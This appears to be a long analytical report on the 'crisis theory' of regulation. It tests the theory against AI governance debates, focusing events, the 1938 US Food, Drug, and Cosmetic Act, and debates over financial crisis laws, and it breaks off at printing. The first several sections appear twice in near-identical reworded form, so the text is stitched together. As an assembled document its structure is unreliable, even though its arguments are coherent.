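# Do societies need a disaster before they regulate an information technology?

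## What does it mean to say that regulation needs a disaster, and how can history test it?

The crisis theory of regulation is the claim that governments write new rules mainly in reaction to disasters, crashes and scandals. In debates about artificial intelligence, it has become a prediction that binding rules will have to wait for a catastrophe. Axios made this forecast in *Don't hold your breath for global AI rules* in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. More recently, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argued in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He notes that the League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, the International Atomic Energy Agency emerged in the shadow of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to their use at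 Ypres. Others, including Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, make the more cautious claim that durable regimes rarely come from foresight alone.

If regulation needs a disaster, people who campaign for early AI law are mostly wasting their effort and would do better to prepare for the aftermath. Some in the industry seem to believe it does. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports a conversation in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described the view of an unnamed AI chief executive that governments will not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered such a disaster the best case, because the alternative is a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. The remark is third-hand and anonymous, so it is evidence only that the idea circulates. But it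 also points to a worry that Cuthbertson (2025) raises in *It's going to take a catastrophic event*, that by the time a catastrophe has persuaded everyone, it may be too late.

That worry reflects an older problem, the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to control when it is new, but nobody knows its effects yet, and by the time they are clear, it has become hard to control. If the crisis theory is right, societies always act late. AI is too new to settle the question by itself, so this report looks at printing, radio, financial disclosure and data protection.

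### What counts as regulation, and what counts as a disaster

Information technology here means any technique for copying, storing, sending or processing information, including printing, radio, computer databases and AI. Company accounts and share prospectuses fit the term less well, since the rules on them govern information itself more than any machine. They belong in the comparison because legislators also had to choose whether to put duties on the people who control the information before or after it had hurt anyone.

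Regulation means binding rules that a public authority makes and can enforce, such as a statute, a licence or a treaty with real obligations. It excludes voluntary pledges and market pressure. Some scholars, such as Kreps (2024) in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, use a much wider definition that counts journalists, investors, users and developers as regulatory actors. Her example is Beacon, a feature Facebook released in 2007 that tracked what its users did on other companies' sites and told their friends what they had bought. Stefan Berteau discovered this while testing the site's privacy settings and published it. Almost 70,000 people signed a petition, advertisers pulled their support, and within a couple of weeks Facebook made the feature opt-in. It later closed Beacon and paid $9.5 million to settle a class action. Congress played no part, so on the narrow definition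 Beacon was a scandal that produced no regulation, even though the backlash restrained the company. The narrow definition is still the right one here, because the crisis theory is about what makes governments act, not companies.

Kreps also points out that old statutes often cover new technologies. American courts apply the 1976 Copyright Act to generative AI, and a 1996 law still governs the moderation of social media. In her account, Congress writes a new law only in the rare cases when a technology has no statutory precedent, as it did for nuclear weapons with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. So the lack of a new law after a disaster may not count as a failure to regulate, because an existing law may already have covered it.

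A disaster is a sudden, visible event in which a technology, or its misuse, does serious harm to many people. A scandal is the exposure of misconduct, or merely of a plan, that causes public outrage, whether or not many people were hurt. Both definitions deliberately leave out slow harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the OECD's finding that definitions of an "AI incident" vary significantly, and points to other fields that have had to deal with harm that builds up through small incidents. European rules on computer failures in finance, for example, add together related incidents that share a root cause. Under the definition used here, a thousand small losses from one fault would count as recorded harm but not as a disaster.

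Regulation can be reactive without a disaster. Reactive regulation responds to harm that has already happened, and anticipatory regulation comes before the harm has happened on any notable scale in that jurisdiction. A law that follows twenty years of petty fraud is reactive, though no catastrophe prompted it. *History's message about regulating AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes roughly this pattern, in which innovators make the rules until their rules begin to infringe on the public interest, and then government steps in. Outrage sometimes drives anticipatory laws too, as when the exposure of a plan leads to a law before the plan has caused any harm.

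### Four claims that share a slogan

People who say that regulation needs a disaster may mean any of four things, and evidence that refutes one often does not refute the others.

The strongest version of the claim is that regulation never comes without a disaster. A single binding rule that came before any serious harm would refute it, but hardly anyone holds this version. Chesterman himself allows that swift action is sometimes possible and gives the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as an example. The softer claim is that regulation rarely comes without a disaster. One counterexample can't refute this, so testing it requires counting laws, including routine ones, and finding what share had no disaster behind them.

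The claim also varies in whether it concerns national or international regulation. Chesterman and Axios are talking about international institutions, which need many governments to agree, while a national statute needs only one legislature. A licensing law that a parliament adopted without a disaster refutes the claim about national law but is only weak evidence against the claim about treaties. The executive in Russell's story seems to have meant government intervention in general. People usually use the slogan this way, citing world wars to predict what Congress will do.

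To say that a disaster is sufficient is to say that regulation reliably follows one. A disaster after which nothing binding happened would refute that claim. Chesterman offers climate change as a warning, since action remains difficult even though scientists broadly agree on the problem. But he describes that crisis as slow-moving, so it does not test whether regulation follows a disaster. For AI, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a theoretical argument against sufficiency by modelling the race between developers towards artificial general intelligence. Many people expect a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens the developers into cooperation, but in the model it mostly fails to do so. If L is the payoff of the developer that leads and F is the payoff of the one that follows, a disaster reduces both by the same amount, D. In simplified form, L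 = a − D and F = b − D, where a and b are the payoffs without a disaster. Each developer is indifferent between leading and following when a = b, whatever the size of D. Learning that disasters are worse than expected therefore does not change the pressure to race.

The same model makes an exception for a warning shot severe enough to make regulators impose liability on developers. Such a disaster can slow the race, but whether regulators will impose liability after one is a historical question that the mathematics doesn't settle.

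Anyone who claims that a disaster is enough to produce regulation can explain away a disaster that produced no law by saying it wasn't bad enough. Economists met the same problem decades ago with the idea that crises cause economic reform. If a crisis counts as severe only when reform follows, the theory can't be proved wrong, so researchers have to fix the measure of severity before they look at the response. *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (Easterly and Drazen, 2001) tested the idea against five indicators and found support on two, only at the extremes. Countries with extremely high inflation did better afterwards than countries with moderately high inflation, and the same held for extreme black market premiums (the gap between the official and the street price of foreign currency). Large budget deficits, large current account deficits and shrinking income per head showed no such pattern. The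 study also measured later economic performance, not the reforms themselves. Later work by Nannicini and co-authors found that reform happens in normal times, and that a financial crisis tends to bring stalemate in democracies and reversal in autocracies. These findings don't carry over directly, because deregulating trade and writing rules for a new technology are different activities, but they do mean that the crisis theory fared poorly in the field where researchers had the best data.

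The two remaining claims are more modest, and I suspect most people who repeat the slogan would settle for them.

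## What does it mean to say that regulation needs a disaster, and how can history test it?

According to the crisis theory of regulation, governments write new rules mainly in reaction to disasters, crashes and scandals. In debates about artificial intelligence, it has become a prediction that binding rules will come only after a catastrophe. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He notes that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second, that the International Atomic Energy Agency came after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks at Ypres. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are more cautious, arguing in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that durable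 regimes rarely come from foresight alone. Axios made much the same forecast in *Don't hold your breath for global AI rules* (2023), about six months after ChatGPT appeared.

If regulation needs a disaster, people who campaign for early AI law are mostly wasting their effort and would do better to prepare for the aftermath. Some in the industry seem to believe it does. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, reports a conversation in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described an unnamed AI chief executive's view that governments will not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered such a disaster the best case, because the alternative is a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. The remark is third-hand and anonymous, so it shows little more than that the idea circulates. Cuthbertson (2025), in *It’s going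 to take a catastrophic event*, raises the worry that by the time a catastrophe has persuaded everyone, it may be too late.

That worry reflects an older problem, the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to control by the time they are clear. If the crisis theory is right, societies always act late. AI is too new to settle by itself whether the theory is right, so this report looks at printing, radio, financial disclosure and data protection.

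### What counts as regulation, and what counts as a disaster

Information technology here means any technique for copying, storing, sending or processing information, including printing, radio, computer databases and AI. Company accounts and share prospectuses stretch the term, since the rules on them govern information more than machines. They belong in the comparison because legislators also had to decide whether to wait until information had hurt someone before putting duties on the people who control it.

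Regulation means binding rules that a public authority makes and can enforce, such as a statute, a licence or a treaty with real obligations. This excludes voluntary pledges and market pressure. Some scholars define it much more broadly. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, counts journalists, investors, users and developers as regulatory actors. She gives the example of Beacon, a feature Facebook released in 2007 that tracked what its users did on other companies' sites and told their friends what they had bought. Stefan Berteau, who had been testing the site's privacy settings, discovered this and published his findings. Almost 70,000 people signed a petition, advertisers pulled their support, and within a couple of weeks Facebook had made the feature opt-in. It later closed Beacon and paid $9.5 million to settle a class action. Congress played no part,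 so on the narrow definition Beacon was a scandal that produced no regulation, even though Facebook changed course. The narrow definition is still the right one for this purpose, because the crisis theory is about governments, not companies.

Kreps also points out that old statutes often cover new technologies. The 1976 Copyright Act is the framework for disputes over the training of generative AI, and a 1996 law still governs the moderation of social media. In her account, Congress rarely writes a new law for a new technology, and does so when no statutory precedent exists, as with nuclear weapons and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. So when no new law follows a disaster, that may not be a failure to regulate, because an existing law may already have applied.

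A disaster is a sudden, visible event in which a technology, or its misuse, does serious harm to many people. A scandal is the exposure of misconduct, or merely of a plan, that causes public outrage, whether or not it hurt many people. Both definitions deliberately exclude slow harm. Definitions of an "AI incident" still vary significantly, according to an OECD finding cited in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), which also draws on other fields that have dealt with harm arriving in small amounts. For example, European rules on computer failures in finance add together related incidents that share a root cause. Under the definition used here, a thousand small losses from one fault would count as recorded harm but not as a disaster.

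Regulation can be reactive without any disaster. Reactive regulation responds to harm that has already happened, while anticipatory regulation comes before the harm has happened on any notable scale in that jurisdiction. A law that follows twenty years of petty fraud is reactive, though no catastrophe prompted it. *History’s message about regulating AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes roughly this kind of reaction without disaster. In its account, innovators make the rules until those rules begin to infringe on the public interest, and then government steps in. By contrast, a law that follows the exposure of a plan to cause harm is anticipatory, even if outrage drove it through, because the harm has not happened.

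### Four claims that share a slogan

People who say that regulation needs a disaster may mean any of four things, and evidence that refutes one often does not refute the others.

The strongest claim is that regulation requires a disaster. A single binding rule that came before any serious harm refutes it, but hardly anyone holds this strict version. Chesterman allows that swift action is sometimes possible and gives the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as an example. The softer claim is that regulation *rarely* comes without a disaster, which one counterexample doesn't refute. Testing it means counting laws, including the dull ones, and working out what share of them came without a disaster.

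The claim can also be about either national or international regulation. Chesterman and Axios are talking about international institutions, which need many governments to agree, while a national statute needs only one legislature. A licensing law that a parliament adopted without a disaster refutes the claim about national law but barely weakens the claim about treaties. People who repeat the slogan tend to mix the two, using world wars as examples to support conclusions about what Congress will do.

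The claim that a disaster is sufficient is a separate one. It means that regulation reliably follows a disaster, and a disaster after which no binding rule appeared would refute it. Chesterman offers climate change as a warning, since action remains difficult despite broad scientific agreement on the problem, but he describes that crisis as slow-moving, so it tests a different claim. For AI, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a theoretical argument by modelling the race between developers towards artificial general intelligence. In the model, a "warning shot", a limited disaster that many people expect to frighten developers into cooperation, mostly fails to do so. In simplified form, the leading developer's payoff is L = a − D and the follower's is F = b − D, where D is the harm from a disaster, which falls equally on both, and a and b are their payoffs before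 that harm. A developer is indifferent between leading and following when L = F, which means a = b, whatever the size of D. Learning that disasters are worse than everyone thought therefore leaves the pressure to race roughly unchanged.

The exception in the model is a warning shot severe enough to make regulators impose liability on developers, which can slow the race. Whether regulators would respond to a disaster that way is a historical question that can't be settled mathematically.

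Anyone who claims that a disaster is enough to produce regulation can explain away a disaster that produced no law by saying it wasn't bad enough. Economists faced the same problem decades ago with the idea that crises cause economic reform. If the only sign of a severe crisis is that reform followed, the theory can't be proved wrong, so severity has to be defined before looking at the response. *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (Easterly and Drazen, 2001) tested the idea against five separate indicators. Economic performance was better after extremely high inflation than after moderately high inflation, and the same held for extreme black market premiums (the gap between the official and the street price of foreign currency). The paper found no similar evidence for large budget deficits, large current account deficits or shrinking income per head. It also measured later economic performance, which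 is only indirect evidence of reform. Nannicini and co-authors, writing in the *Economic Journal* in 2021, found that reforms happen in normal times, and that after financial crises democracies stall on reform and autocracies reverse it. These findings don't carry over directly to regulation, because opening up an economy is different from writing rules for a new technology, but they give the crisis theory much weaker support than its popularity would suggest.

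The two remaining claims are more modest. One is that a disaster speeds regulation up, either as a focusing event that draws everyone's attention to the problem at once, or by opening a policy window in which a stalled bill can pass. A law that passed on its sponsors' existing timetable, or no sooner than similar laws in countries that had no disaster, would refute this claim. It is the hardest of the four to test, because nobody can observe when the law would have passed without the disaster. The best evidence is usually a bill that sat untouched for years and then moved within weeks of the disaster.

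The other claim is that a disaster shapes the content of the law. This is easier to test, because the texts can be compared. If the final act repeats a draft or a foreign statute that predates the disaster, the disaster shaped little of it. This claim can be true even where the rest are false, since a country that was going to legislate anyway may add a clause that makes sense only as a response to a recent accident.

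### Questions to put to each case

Sorting a historical case under these claims takes four questions.

1. *What harm was on record when the law passed, and who called it harm?* A king, a guild and a reading public may give different answers. A prophecy of harm is not a record of it, either. Brookings recalls an Ohio school board that called the steam railway a device of Satan, and others who predicted that passing trains would stop cows grazing and hens laying. The railway rules that did come dealt with rates and worker safety.
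2. *Did the harm happen in the same technology and the same country?* Legislators can borrow a disaster from a neighbour or from an older machine. Their law is anticipatory at home, but it makes a weak counterexample to the necessity claim, because a disaster did the persuading somewhere.
3. *Did a draft or a foreign model exist before the event?* If so, the event may have supplied votes while the ideas came from elsewhere.
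4. *What did the event change?* It might be the timing, a particular clause, the size of the majority, or nothing at all. Nuclear weapons show why the order of events cannot answer this alone. Chesterman traces the international agency to the destruction of two cities. Kreps explains the American statute of 1946 by the lack of any existing law that fitted. Both accounts put the bombs first, and only in his does the harm do the work.

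### Two ways to get the count wrong

Chesterman's list starts from existing institutions and looks back for the crisis behind each. This is the right way to test whether a crisis is necessary, provided the list includes institutions with no crisis behind them, which are easy to forget because nothing dramatic happened. It cannot test whether a disaster is sufficient, because a disaster that led to nothing would never be on the list. To find such cases, one has to start from the disasters and look forward. For example, hackers emptied the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, which stopped withdrawals in 2014, and press coverage forced its owner to admit the loss. According to Kreps, exchanges then tightened their security but no statute followed, so a history of cryptocurrency laws would have no reason to mention the hack.

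The other problem is that scandals are common. If they are common enough, nearly every law will follow one, whatever caused the law. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a historian finds that 9 of 12 laws passed within five years of a scandal. If scandals occur in 80% of all five-year periods, then about 9.6 of 12 laws passed on random dates would also follow a scandal that closely (12 × 0.8). The historian's 9 is slightly below what chance would produce, so it doesn't support the crisis theory.

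How much a count of 9 proves depends almost entirely on that background rate:

| Share of five-year periods with a scandal | Laws out of 12 expected to follow one by chance | Probability of 9 or more by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.6 | about 79% |
| 50% | 6 | about 7% |
| 20% | 2.4 | less than 0.01% |

At the 80% rate even a perfect 12 out of 12 would come up by luck about 7% of the time.

A shorter window helps. If scandals occur independently from year to year, an 80% chance over five years means roughly a 27% chance in any single year. By chance, only about 3 of the 12 laws would then fall within a year of a scandal, so 9 would be far more than expected. Legislatures are slow, though, so a one-year window excludes laws that responded to a scandal but took three years to draft. Requiring the scandal to concern the same subject as the law also helps, as long as the historian decides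 what counts as the same subject before seeing which laws passed.

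## How does a disaster turn into a law, and what kind of law results?

Even a careful count of the laws that follow scandals can't show whether the scandals helped cause them. To find out, a historian needs a theory of what a disaster changes inside a legislature, and can then look for each change in the historical record. Much of the research on these changes concerns oil spills, financial crashes and poisonous medicines.

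### From the event to the vote

The process starts when a disaster draws attention to a danger. A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. A company or an agency often knows about a danger years before anyone else and can present it as it likes, but a focusing event removes that advantage. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, used natural disasters and industrial accidents to show that most such events change which issues dominate a policy field. They can also mobilize interest groups, which then fight over whether to widen the issue or contain it. After a tanker runs aground, for example, an environmental group will want to discuss the whole oil industry, while the tanker's owner will want to discuss only the captain.

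Attention to a danger also attracts more attention, a process that Kuran and Sunstein (1999) call an availability cascade in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. If a newspaper reports that a chemical made three children ill, readers talk about it, which makes the example easier to recall, so more people find the danger plausible and mention it too. Some people join in because so many others seem convinced, and some who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to look indifferent to sick children. Within weeks a legislator may face what looks like unanimous alarm, although hardly anyone has learned anything new since the first report. Activists sometimes set off cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein think this does good in some cases and harm in others, since a cascade can spread a true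 warning as easily as a false one.

Alarm over a disaster leads people to press for a law only if they blame something a law could have changed, rather than bad luck or a careless victim. This is why the people who want a law and the people it would bind often spend the first weeks after a disaster arguing about its cause.

Opponents of a safety rule normally have a large advantage because of a collective-action problem. Suppose a rule is worth $2 a year to each of 100 million people and would cost 20 firms $5 million a year each. It would bring $200 million in benefits for $100 million in costs each year. But each firm has good reason to spend heavily to stop it, while no citizen will give up an afternoon for $2. The economist Mancur Olson called a large, scattered group like this a "latent group". Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, applies the idea to investors. He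 argues that small, well-funded lobbies usually beat them until a major crisis encourages "political entrepreneurs", such as an ambitious senator, to take on the cost of organising them. A disaster also makes it riskier to oppose a rule openly, because a firm that lobbies against a safety law while newspapers are printing photographs of the dead may lose customers.

Legislators then need something to vote on quickly. Romano (2014), in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, draws on the idea of the policy window from political scientist John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. When a focusing event coincides with a shift in the national mood, a window opens, and people who have been promoting some policy for years present it as the solution to the new problem. Nobody has time to design a law from scratch, so the law's contents depend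 heavily on what someone had already written. Kingdon also doubts that the press puts issues on the agenda by itself. He thinks it mostly affects policy indirectly, through public opinion or by magnifying movements that had already started elsewhere.

### The American drug law of 1938

Carpenter and Sin (2007) write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that it is "now a commonplace assertion" that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They mention Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and the Bhopal gas leak among the usual examples. They study the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which Congress passed eight months after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people. The act looks like a perfect case for the crisis theory, and it is unusually well documented because one of the people who drafted the original bill wrote its history a few months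 after it became law.

According to the law professor David Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, the campaign for a new food and drug law began in 1933, when Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, set up a group to replace the 1906 law. The old law regulated labels but not advertising, and it did not cover cosmetics. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill that June without having read all of it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Department of Agriculture, could not legally spend money lobbying Congress, so it assembled an exhibition of dangerous and fraudulent products that it had no power to stop. A columnist named the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors".

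The resistance was close to what the collective-action account would predict. Every member of the House had food or drug producers in his district, and the newspapers, which earned part of their income from patent-medicine advertising, barely covered the bill. In five years the *New York Times* ran one front-page story on it, about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. In April 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict the FDA's power to seize a mislabelled product in many places at once, and then passed the weakened bill. The House passed its own version in 1936, but the two chambers disagreed over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should police advertising. The House rejected a compromise by 190 votes to 70, and the bill failed. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, and the House had still not acted on it when people began to die that autumn.

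The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections, in liquid form, so it dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. It checked the result only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The FDA recovered almost all of the 240 gallons. Its only legal ground was that the label was false, because an "elixir" has to contain alcohol and this one did not. Cavers counted at least 73 deaths and perhaps more than 90. Historians now use the figure 105, and the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* adds that the elixir put over 300 people in hospital.

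The deaths clearly changed the content of the law. Before the end of the year Copeland introduced a separate bill that barred a new drug from interstate commerce until the Secretary of Agriculture had found that it was not unsafe. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and a House committee wrote a fuller version into the main bill. None of the earlier drafts would have required such a finding. Cavers thought it quite possible that the elixir would have killed people even if Congress had enacted the original bill in 1933, because the drafters had built on the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after products had gone on sale. Looking back, he thought a general licensing system would have been politically impossible at the time.

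The deaths had little visible effect on the other disputes. In March 1938, only months after the poisonings, Congress gave control of food and drug advertising to the FTC, which had lobbied for it and did not want stronger penalties. Apple-growers, who worried about limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticide sprays left on fruit, then persuaded a House committee to add a clause letting any federal district court suspend the new regulations. The Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, said keeping the old law would be better than enacting the bill with that clause, but the House passed it anyway. Negotiators softened the clause only when they reconciled the House and Senate versions. The new-drug clause probably went through so easily because no manufacturer wanted to be seen defending untested medicine. But nobody blamed the apple-growers for the elixir, and they went on lobbying as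 before.

It is harder to say whether the deaths made the law pass sooner. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an article for the FDA's own magazine, holds that Congress had resolved most of the arguments by 1937 and that the deaths hastened the end. That fits badly with the fights over advertising and apples, which both came to a head in 1938. The Senate had already passed the bill twice before the poisonings, and Cavers says there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. The House, which had failed to act the year before, did act after the poisonings, so the deaths may have helped. They are weak evidence that a disaster can speed up a law, but much better evidence that it can shape what the law contains.

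Officials also had to turn the deaths into an argument for regulation, as two reviews of *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter's 2010 history of the FDA, describe. According to the review in Asterisk, written by a former FDA employee, newspapers gave the poisonings limited coverage until a government report drew attention to the death of a young white girl. Reason Foundation's review, *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, says that Wallace distributed photographs of the girl, who was six, and that FDA officials used her death to argue for a licensing system. Asterisk describes the victims as mostly African-American men, whom the press ignored, while Reason Foundation treats that as a misleading early picture, since the medicine was sold nationally and was especially suited to children. In both accounts, the agency already wanted more power and knew how to use the event to argue for it. The pressure fell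 on Congress more than on voters, since Cavers suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew that a new law existed.

The pattern returned in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia. The FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had declined to approve it for sale in the United States. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to reform drug regulation was failing in Congress when his subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which published it in July. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the law in October. The disaster won the bill the votes it needed, but the law's best-known provision addressed a different problem. It requires companies to prove that a drug works. Thalidomide's problem was that it was dangerous, which the 1938 law already covered.

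### Why many disasters lead to no law

A disaster can fail to produce a law at any step in the process. If it had a 70% chance of getting through each of five steps (attention, blame, weaker opposition, a ready proposal and a vote in time), only about 17% of disasters would end in a law (0.7⁵). The 70% is invented and the steps are not independent, but the example shows how disasters could have a real effect even if most of them produce no law.

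Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concludes that different kinds of disaster lead to different kinds of politics. His clearest contrast is between the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Three Mile Island reactor accident. The Exxon Valdez, a tanker, ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and outrage at the highly visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock over federal oil spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was at least as frightening, but its effects were intangible and it had less concrete results. Birkland attributes this partly to nuclear politics already being highly polarised. Opponents of nuclear power could treat the accident as proof that reactors were unsafe, and supporters could point out that the damage had stayed almost entirely inside the plant, so few people had to change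 sides.

After fourteen years of deadlock, Congress already had oil spill bills and committees that knew the subject when the tanker hit the reef. The deadlock may be evidence that oil spill legislation needed a disaster, but the disaster led to a law partly because of this earlier work. In a field without such bills and committees, a comparable disaster would have made the front pages, but Congress would have had no bill ready to pass.

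How concentrated a disaster's harm is also seems to matter. Mowl, a student summarizing Kingdon's book, reports that officials mentioned crises more often in transport than in health policy, which Kingdon explains partly by how visible an event is and how concentrated its effects are. A plane crash can kill two hundred people at once in one place, while a hospital infection may kill more people, but one at a time in different towns.

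By that measure, most harm from information technology makes a poor focusing event. A stolen database can hurt a million people, but each loses a little, at a different time, and few can trace the loss to the theft. This is a problem for the crisis theory in the field where people now use it most, because if law had to wait for a vivid disaster, there should be very little law on information technology.

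### Are laws made in a crisis good laws?

There is reason to expect bad laws when legislators pass existing proposals under pressure from frightened voters. Romano, who teaches at Yale Law School, makes this case about American financial regulation. Her main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis and runs to 848 pages, against 37 for the Banking Act of 1933. She argues that in a crisis nobody yet understands what has gone wrong, but legislators who want to be re-elected have to be seen doing something. So they recycle proposals designed for other problems, or leave the hard decisions to regulators. Dodd-Frank called for 400 new rules and 87 studies, and by its first anniversary the agencies had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that Congress delegates this much to avoid blame, since members can take credit if the rules work and criticise the agency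 if they don't.

The dates support her point about the lack of information. Congress passed Dodd-Frank in July 2010, six months before the commission it had set up to investigate the causes of the crisis reported. Research on technology often treats incidents as a source of knowledge. Lupo (2023) argues in *Risky Artificial Intelligence* that each adverse event in the history of high technology let people gather information that they later used to regulate. That is true over decades, but a policy window may close before the investigators have finished.

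Romano also complains that hasty laws are hard to undo. Congress separated commercial and investment banking in 1933 and didn't repeal the separation until 1999. It took eleven years to make fairly small changes to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, and eight to exempt the smallest firms from one requirement of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its 2002 response to a run of accounting scandals. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, her follow-up article, calls this pattern an "Iron Law", in which a crisis leads to an off-the-rack solution with inevitable flaws, and the new status quo is then hard to revise. She thinks legislators can't hold back after a crisis, so she wants them to put expiry dates in crisis laws, which would make Congress review each one when more is known. She would also let regulators waive rules and, where possible, test them on a small scale.

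Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, agrees that securities reform seems to pass only after crashes and that the laws often contain flaws, but he draws the opposite lesson. He sees a crisis as a brief period when investors can beat a better-organised industry, which regains its influence once the crisis ends. He calls what follows the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Regulators carry out the new law with growing hesitation and enforce it weakly, and Congress eventually erodes it. Regulators had already significantly relaxed Dodd-Frank's rules on executive pay by early 2012, less than two years after the law passed. On this view, flaws in a crisis law are a minor worry because they are usually removed quickly as the law is weakened. An expiry date would help the industry by forcing a new vote when the lobbyists were still there and the public had lost interest.

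Romano and Coffee disagree largely because they compare crisis laws with different alternatives. Romano compares a crisis law with the better-informed law that Congress could write a few years later. Coffee thinks that later law would never pass, so he compares the crisis law with no law at all. Both arguments have weaknesses. Romano also criticises the Basel accord, the international standards for bank capital that central bankers and regulators have been negotiating since the late 1980s, mostly outside any panic. She thinks these experts made the financial system more fragile too. If so, haste explains less than she suggests, and the problem is regulating something that changes faster than anyone can understand it. Coffee has to explain why legislatures sometimes act against organised interests without a crisis. Nannicini and co-authors found that economic reforms happen in normal times,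 which is some evidence against his theory, although many economic reforms have organised winners as well as losers.

Other remedies try to keep public attention from fading. Taub (2015), in *Regulating in the Light*, observes that the largest American banks were bigger six years after the 2008 crisis began than before it, and proposes that Congress hold public hearings after a crisis to sustain support for reform. Kuran and Sunstein propose nearly the opposite, which is to insulate civil servants more from mass demands for regulation and to build a public scientific database so that people rely less on what others seem to believe. Taub's proposal makes sense if Coffee is right about who prevails between crises, while Kuran and Sunstein's makes sense if mistaken public beliefs are the bigger danger.

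### What evidence would settle the dispute

Romano expects crisis laws to stay on the books with their mistakes, while Coffee expects them to weaken. Their examples don't conflict, because hers are mostly about the text of statutes and his are mostly about what agencies do with them. Congress can leave a statute unchanged while enforcement weakens, so firms still pay for compliance but the public loses the protection. A fair test would follow a set of crisis laws for about twenty years, record amendments, agency budgets and penalties separately, and do the same for laws on similar subjects passed in calm years. If both groups needed correcting equally often, crises would not explain the laws' flaws.

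The statistical evidence is still limited. Trebbi (2024), commenting on a test of the Iron Law, points out that it covers only the three banking crises between 1915 and 2016, although there were twelve crises of various kinds in that period. He asks why a law with such a general name would not also cover an inflation crisis and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Three cases are also too few to show much. If half of all comparable periods would have brought a major law anyway, all three would have done so by chance one time in eight. Trebbi also doubts that the wording of a statute is a good measure of how strict it is, and the same objection applies to counting pages. He calls the test's conclusions about whether the laws did good or harm speculative.

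Expiry dates would be easier to study, since some laws already have them. Researchers could look at what happened when those dates arrived and who lobbied. It would support Romano if lawmakers regularly used new evidence to repair the laws, and Coffee if provisions lapsed quietly after an industry campaign.

Romano's account fits the 1962 drug law much better than the earlier one. Copeland introduced his new-drug clause within weeks of the deaths and the Senate never debated it, which is the sort of lawmaking she distrusts. Yet more than twenty years later, the FDA used that clause to keep thalidomide off the American market. Critics of the 1962 law at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, say that it would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy that got it passed, and that it has caused deaths ever since because companies developed fewer useful drugs. The former FDA employee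 in Asterisk accepts that the agency's demands have made drugs slower and sometimes prohibitively expensive to develop, but credits the agency with making randomised trials standard practice. Choosing between these views requires knowing how many good drugs the law stopped companies from developing and how many useless ones it kept off the market.

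## Was the printing press regulated before it caused trouble?

When Martin Luther attacked the Catholic Church in 1517, popes, bishops and city governments had already been making rules for printers for nearly fifty years. Several of those rules imposed pre-publication censorship, meaning that an official had to approve a text before anyone could print or sell it. Printing can still look like a strong case for the crisis theory because the familiar story begins with Luther, whose ideas printers spread across Germany, and treats censorship as the response of frightened rulers.

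### The rules that came before Luther

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. By 1480, 121 European towns had presses, according to Kawohl's *Commentary on Privileges of the Imperial Senate*.

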